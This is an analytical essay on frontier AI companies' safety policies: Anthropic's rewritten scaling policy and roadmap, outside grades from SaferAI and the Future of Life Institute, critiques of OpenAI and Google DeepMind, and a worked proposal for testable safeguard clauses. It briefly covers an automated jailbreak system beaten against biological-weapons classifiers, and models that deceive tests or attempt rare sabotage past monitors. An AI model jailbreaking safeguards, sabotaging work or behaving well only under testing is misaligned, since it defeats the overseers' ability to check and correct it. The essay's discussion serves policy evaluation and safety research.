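Anthropic's first policy described specific technical and operational safeguards for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2024, the company made the ASL-3 requirements less specific, so that they set the result to achieve and let it choose the methods. In 2026, it stopped listing controls for future levels. It says lists for more capable models turned out to be "overly rigid". Its policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue, such as that stealing the model would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause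 a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for the protections it already has.

Suppose a policy requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights. An auditor can quickly check whether a company follows this rule, but the company could follow it and still lose the weights through a flaw in its cloud software. A policy that requires a strong argument that the weights are safe from theft would cover the flaw too, but someone has to decide whether the argument is strong enough.

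At Anthropic, that is usually the company itself. Mowshowitz objects to this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. That goes a little too far, since Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections and to delay in a few situations, but it fairly describes how the policy treats most future dangers.

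Anthropic replaced the lists with two regular publications. Its Risk Reports describe the current danger, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Missing a goal doesn't oblige the company to hold back a model.

### What the first policies achieved

Anthropic had hoped that its 2023 policy would push its own staff to build safeguards, encourage competitors to adopt similar policies, create agreement about the risks as models reached each threshold, and prepare for a time when governments would help with the hardest protections.

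Anthropic says the first two hopes for its policy largely came true. The policy led Anthropic to develop its classifiers. OpenAI adopted a similar framework about three months later, and Google DeepMind did so after about eight. Lawmakers then drew on these policies. The other two hopes were not met. Models reached what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", where test results could not rule out a dangerous ability but were too weak to support a convincing public case that the danger was high. Meanwhile, the US government prioritized competitiveness and growth.

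Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It decided against this because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. That was the right choice, since a standard that sounded strict but was easy to meet would have misled the public more than an openly weaker promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023. He considers protection against jailbreaks the old policy's clearest success. Strong filters required work from many departments and from partners that run the models on their own platforms, and most of these people had other priorities. The policy made it clear to them that the company's leaders wanted this done. Even so, Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

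The policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, but Karnofsky worries that this focus on protecting model weights took attention away from many small, ordinary improvements. Employees also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against skilled insiders.

The policy worked worst for the higher levels. Protection against state attackers looked so difficult that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Crossing one of the higher thresholds might have forced a pause, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

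The strongest part of the case for the rewrite is that a company has a reason not to make an honest finding that will hurt it. This is credible because it is awkward for someone at Anthropic to admit. Anthropic responded by making such a finding less damaging to itself, but it could also have let someone outside the company decide.

The Roadmap applies Karnofsky's main lesson, which is that a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a race, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record.

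### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to the Roadmap, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of former goals. The table shows the status of seven goals on October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start unconventional "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Anthropic reported on April 2 that it had started two, and later that it had broadly completed their first stage |
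| Study how data retention affects safety | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; Anthropic set no follow-up goal but began a project outside the Roadmap |
| Find jailbreaks better than bug bounty participants do | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
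| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Make a wide range of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Still open |

The jailbreak goal is the Roadmap's best, because Anthropic said in advance how it would judge success. It built an automated system to find jailbreaks and tested it with eight questions on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission from the bounties in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The result suggests that attackers with a similar system could find jailbreaks much faster than people do.

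The security projects went less smoothly. One was to build a small-scale version of Anthropic's operations under extreme security, including networks with no outside connection. Its first deadline slipped by 138 days because Anthropic moved people to more general security improvements. The company built prototypes to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, but did not focus on the physical security measures it had planned. The other project produced a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal an attacker who had secretly altered a model.

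The retired goal is the most worrying result because it was the only goal in the Roadmap's alignment category. Anthropic did much of what it had promised, including regular tests of its models' behaviour, but it tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data and rewards against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping makes sense if the checks were redundant, but they may not have been sensitive enough to find problems. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would work best.

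The Roadmap said that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that Anthropic expected to achieve most of its goals by then. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research on November 10, 22 days after the October update. The goals for investigating attacks and keeping central records were not due until January, and the alignment goal had no replacement.

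Still, outsiders can see all of this because the goals were specific and Anthropic kept the old versions online. Its earlier policies never properly defined the safeguards for the higher levels, so nobody could tell how far the company was from having them.

### Will other companies use the change as an excuse?

In a GovAI assessment that gives their own views rather than the organisation's, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say they at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but became more positive on closer reading. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause.

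Researchers at GovAI see three choices Anthropic could have made. It could have kept the promise and paused, in which case it might have lost its place among the leading developers. It could have kept the promise and used the policy's escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency in return. The researchers prefer the last choice, which is also the most honest. But Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise, such as to delay a release by up to three months while it finished a missing safeguard. The researchers wanted more firm commitments, including minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

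Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that it will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken its own policies. Many developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's. If Anthropic says a promise to pause is unrealistic, a competitor can drop its own without publishing anything like a Risk Report or a Roadmap.

There was little sign of this at OpenAI in the following months. Its September guidelines for training runs, which followed a serious incident at the company, were stricter than what came before. This evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI's new framework is still to come and smaller developers attract less attention.

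Williams and Freund also argued that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it needs its competitors to act too. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Amodei outlined a law in November, and the company now promises in the Roadmap to make proposals on embedded evaluators by December 15 and on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

### Learning or retreat?

Companies may revise their policies because they learn from experience which rules work, or because competition makes expensive rules harder to keep. Each reason would lead to a different pattern of revisions.

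| | If companies are learning | If companies are retreating |
|---|---|---|
| Which clauses change | Any that work badly | Mainly those that could delay a model or cost a lot |
| Direction | Some become stricter and others looser | Expensive clauses become looser, while cheap ones on reporting may become stricter |
| Timing | After an incident, a test or an attempt to apply the rule | Before an expensive rule takes effect |

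Timing is the weakest of these tests, because a company often discovers what is wrong with a rule while preparing to apply it, so honest learning can also produce last-minute changes. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders about a week before it activated ASL-3. As its models approached its threshold for automated research, it interpreted the threshold in ways that made it harder to meet. It turned security against state attackers into a recommendation 259 days before announcing that it had met that threshold. All three changes made the policy easier to satisfy. If learning were the whole explanation, at least one of them would probably have made the policy harder to satisfy.

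Anthropic also loosened its escape clause in steps. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026, Anthropic had dropped the general promise that the clause made an exception to.

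Other changes are better explained by learning. In 2024 Anthropic began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from its thresholds. This made expensive safeguards more likely to apply, and the company activated ASL-3 about seven months later. OpenAI also made a costly rule, compulsory monitoring, stricter. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared, so the rewrite was not a sudden reaction to a particular model.

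Learning therefore explains most of the changes to testing and reporting, while competitive pressure better explains the changes to Anthropic's most demanding promises. The explanations overlap, because Anthropic says it learned that it can't keep those promises alone.

A company that drops a promise to wait may still wait. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is evidence that the company hasn't simply given up on caution, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

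OpenAI's experience in August shows that a firm promise can hold even when keeping it slows work on a valuable model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as it had promised in its framework in 2025. Eleven days after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. If the new version keeps that requirement and adds firm rules for training and testing, OpenAI will have learned from the summer's failures. Replacing the requirement with goals and reports would be better explained as a retreat.

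## What an adequate policy would have to contain

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, took its standard for safety policies from industries that already manage serious dangers, such as aviation and nuclear power. METR's list of common elements covers what companies usually include, which isn't necessarily what they need to include. How often a policy has changed doesn't determine whether its latest version is good enough.

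### SaferAI's framework

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides a developer's work into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

To identify risks, a developer starts with those in the published literature. It may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the developer's model. Staff and outsiders then run open-ended tests to look for dangers nobody has listed. For example, a developer may have considered only what its model learned in training. If the model can read very long prompts, a user can supply the missing knowledge as documents, and the developer has to revise its risk assessment. Finally, the developer works out step by step how each danger could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers do this in both directions, tracing a fault forward to its consequences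 and an accident back to its possible causes.

The analysis begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, but they want companies to publish their own until then. A company can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so it translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurable indicators. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, track the danger, and key control indicators, such as how often attackers get past the filters, track the safeguards.

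The two indicators form an if-then rule. In the paper's invented example, if a model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, it needs security at RAND's level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Once a developer has fixed its tolerance and measured the danger, it can calculate how good the safeguards must be. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 200 chance each year that skilled attackers use its model to cause a biological catastrophe, and it expects five serious attempts a year. The filters may then fail only as often as this equation allows:

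5 × chance of success once the filters fail × failure rate of the filters = 0.005

| Chance that an attempt succeeds once the filters fail | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% |

As the model becomes more helpful to attackers, the filters have to improve in proportion. If the company can't make them good enough, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development, which goes further than delaying a release.

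A rule like this works only if the company knows what real-world risk a test score corresponds to. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, in several rounds, which hacking tasks a model would have to master to make a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company, and then testing models on those tasks.

Treating the risk involves securing the weights, protecting the model in use with filters and other measures, and establishing what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. They wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that could give strong guarantees for a large language model, so they ask developers for a credible plan to create one.

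The proposed governance structure has different people make decisions, challenge them and check them. A named senior manager is responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer challenges those managers but makes no risk decisions, and internal auditors report to a board committee. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer wouldn't meet this standard, because the officer both runs the policy and approves releases.

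Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this before the final training run, because good security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release approaches. They admit that the analysis is the weakest part. Researchers don't yet understand in detail how AI would cause many of these harms, and current methods can't rigorously show that a safeguard keeps the risk below a given tolerance. This is a serious gap because the if-then rules depend on being able to show that.

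### The grades so far

Two organisations have published detailed grades. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turns the framework into 65 criteria and scores twelve companies' policies on a scale from 0 to 100%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety policies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including whistleblower protection, safety benchmarks and military use. A panel of seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the results.

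| Company | Stelling and colleagues: policy | Future of Life Institute: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
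| Z.ai (China) | No policy | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No policy | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek (China) | No policy | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | No policy | F | F |

In SaferAI's study, a company that copied the best existing clause for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where copying would bring a company to 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, although appointing an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough. No company scored above 10% on dangers its policy doesn't list, so there was no good clause to copy. Microsoft had the third-best score for treating risks but tied for last at identifying them.

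Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index. Its April 2026 policy added loss of control to the risks it covers. xAI's score fell from 1.17 out of 4.3 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 dropped. xAI's Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The reviewers for the 2026 index found that xAI's policy does not connect crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

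The three Chinese companies have signed a set of general safety commitments from a Chinese government research institute but have published no policies of their own. The institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge these companies only by American and European practices. Even so, the reviewers' main recommendation was that the companies publish policies.

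### What the grades leave out

SaferAI's study graded only the text of the policies, so its scores don't measure how careful a company's staff are or whether the company follows its policy. It checked whether a policy contains a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, which came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still had the promise to pause, and doesn't describe the current version.

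The index considers what companies do as well as what they promise, but its reviewers depend on public information and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so they can't see how well a company protects its weights. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. On one indicator, companies get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is a political position more than a safety practice. The scores also don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes.

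The evidence also ends on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's later changes. Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and the institute had added two indicators between the two scores.

Both graders put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and xAI well behind, but their agreement is only partly independent because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead because Meta's policy describes threats more concretely and Google's has more discretionary wording. The index ranks Google higher, both on its framework and overall. SaferAI's score is more useful for learning what a company has committed to do, and the index is more useful for judging the company as a whole.

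### Close readings of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, identifies specific wording to fix, which grades don't. It was published by AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project tracking AI companies' safety practices. The review calls the new framework clearly better than the old one, partly because it covers misaligned models inside the company. Its main complaint is that OpenAI never states how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Under the framework, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a company could write that about any danger and any safeguard. The High threshold for biology is similarly vague, since it doesn't specify whether a model must help one novice in 10,000 or all of them.

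The review's main concern is misalignment. OpenAI's framework suggests that good behaviour in tests could count as evidence that a model is safe. But a model that attempted sabotage once in a million tasks would have a 99% chance of completing 10,000 tests without attempting it.

OpenAI also hadn't specified its safeguards for models at the Critical level. Its promise to wait for them worked as a backstop in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed Astra's development, but planning the safeguards in 2025 might have shortened the delay.

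The index's reviewers also criticized OpenAI for letting senior leaders override its Safety Advisory Group and for using at least one model widely inside the company before outside testers had finished. OpenAI has since changed some of this. Its September guidelines let any one of several senior leaders stop a training run, and it now requires a safety review before employees use a new model. These changes clarify who decides and when, but OpenAI still judges for itself how much evidence is enough.

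*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in Frontier Risk, a newsletter GovAI staff write in a personal capacity, welcomes the Tracked levels and stronger security in the April 2026 version but finds the new governance section thin. Google says that it allocates responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but it doesn't specify who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. It may consult outsiders "as needed". For biological weapons, the only difference between the Tracked and Critical levels is that the first refers to "significant" harm and the second to "severe" harm, and Google doesn't explain where significant harm becomes severe.

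Version 3.1 improved on earlier versions, which lacked this section. Google signed the White House accord in September, and it could answer most of the remaining criticism by adding the accord's layers of control to its framework, naming those responsible and stating their powers.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that both companies' plans for future security are also weak. Google's plans go no higher than SL4, and OpenAI promises only to write a higher standard later. The article predicts that companies will abandon such plans when they become expensive. It suggests that a company that can't afford SL5 should at least be able to demonstrate better security than its competitors, and should publicly admit that the industry's security is poor because companies are rushing.

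### Rewriting one vague promise

OpenAI's clause on misuse begins, "Safeguards should sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The table gives a version of this clause for one danger, using the scoring rule from Anthropic's tests of its classifiers. The numbers that don't come from that rule are invented.

| Part | New wording | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The safeguards must keep people from getting detailed help to grow and spread a known pathogen | Testing an easier subject |
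| Test | An outside evaluator gives 59 expert teams 100 hours each to defeat the safeguards on the version customers will use | Testing only old jailbreaks that the filters already block |
| Pass mark | No team gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of eight secret questions | Calling any result sufficient |
| Deadline | The evaluator publishes a pass or fail before release, and repeats the test every six months | Releasing the model first and testing it later |
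| Decision-maker | Only the head of safety can approve the release, and only after a pass | Leaving nobody responsible |
| Consequence | After a failed or missed test, the company withholds the model, or blocks its biology answers within 24 hours if it is already on sale, until it passes with new teams | Turning a failure into a goal for next year |

Without access to confidential information, an outsider could tell whether the company had kept this promise, because the evaluator publishes the result and the release date is public.

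The number of teams, 59, comes from the earlier example, in which the filters could fail no more than 5% of the time. If each team had a 5% chance of success, all 59 would fail only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If all 59 do fail, we can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%, provided the teams work independently and are as good as real attackers. The next table shows what stricter limits would cost at $50,000 a team.

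| Failure rate to rule out | Teams that must all fail | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1.45 million |
| 5% | 59 | $2.95 million |
| 1% | 299 | $14.95 million |

A frontier developer can afford any of these, but recruiting enough people would be harder. Anthropic's first bounty on its classifiers had about 183 active participants, while this test would need 299 teams of experts.

Strict tests can also fail good safeguards. Filters with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the allowed rate, would fail the 59-team test about 45% of the time, because they fail if even one team succeeds. Allowing one success among 93 teams gives the same confidence and reduces the chance of failing these filters to about 24%. The company would have to choose between these rules before the test, since it could otherwise pick the one its model had passed.

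### What precision costs when the science is young

The pass mark depends on guesses about attackers, so it might be wrong, and a precise number can make those guesses look better founded than they are. A company would also be tempted to build filters that do well on this kind of test and worse on everything else. Keeping the questions secret and changing the teams would help prevent this.

A badly chosen pass mark does more damage if nobody can change it. The policy could let the company revise the mark as long as it publishes its reasons first and applies the new mark only to models it hasn't yet tested. The company could then learn from experience without changing the mark to pass a model that had just failed.

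Precise promises also increase a company's legal exposure. Stelling and colleagues regard that exposure as part of the accountability these policies are supposed to provide. They are right, but the exposure also explains why few companies will make such promises unless their competitors have to as well.

A company would have the most difficulty writing the same clause for misalignment, because no test exists that a safe model would pass and a deceptive one would reliably fail. The company could still make a narrower promise, for example that its monitors will catch 95% of the sabotage attempts that an outside team plants among an agent's ordinary work. But this would test the monitors only on kinds of sabotage that people had thought of, and a capable model might think of others. A company should write precise clauses where measurement is possible and admit plainly where it isn't.

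### Could any policy be adequate?

Some people who accept all these criticisms still think flexible company policies can be enough. Researchers at GovAI don't expect today's policies to remain adequate, and they warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. Nobody yet knows the right standard to set for most dangers, so a company that can change its rules quickly may be safer than one that is bound to a mistaken rule. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory within weeks of learning about the Hugging Face breach, and few legislatures could have acted that fast.

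But immature science doesn't explain why so many policies lack an auditor or a clear decision-maker. Companies have also used their flexibility to relax promises that would be expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current policies may do more to help a company improve itself than to help outsiders hold it to account. Flexibility would be easier to defend if someone outside the company had to approve its use.

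That is close to the second view, that only enforceable external standards can be adequate. Airlines don't choose their own acceptable crash rate, and the people a pandemic would kill never agreed to let an AI company decide how much risk is acceptable. A rule that binds every developer also removes the excuse that rivals are less careful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a durable replacement.

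The strongest reply is that regulators don't know the right standards either. A government setting a risk tolerance now would rely on the same immature risk models as the companies, and could approve a dangerous system. Laws also don't guarantee good practice. Mistral came last in the index despite being based in the European Union, though this example is weaker than it looks because Europe began enforcing its rules two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Regulators could still require the rewritten clause on biology, or close several of the gaps the Commons committee listed, without first solving alignment.

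The third view is that no policy is adequate for the systems companies are now trying to build, so companies should stop trying to build them. The best argument for this view comes from ordinary risk management. Campos and colleagues would halt development whenever a developer can't meet the required level of control, and nobody knows how to meet it for a system much more capable than people. No company's plans for controlling such systems scored above D+ in the index, and reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who served on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that the lack of progress toward credible safety plans was "scandalous". Another panellist, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

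However, a complete stop could slow the safety research that might make it safe to continue, and a stop by only the more careful companies could leave the least careful ones in the lead. The leading companies say they would support a pause only if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, and none has committed to stopping first. Existing models would also remain in use, so their developers would still need filters, security and monitoring.

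These replies are good reasons to prepare a joint stop carefully and exempt safety research from it, but they don't show that anyone can control a much more capable system. The case for stopping is therefore strongest for models that could automate AI research and quickly produce such a system. It is much weaker for models only slightly better than those already on sale, because their main danger is misuse and developers can measure how well their safeguards work.
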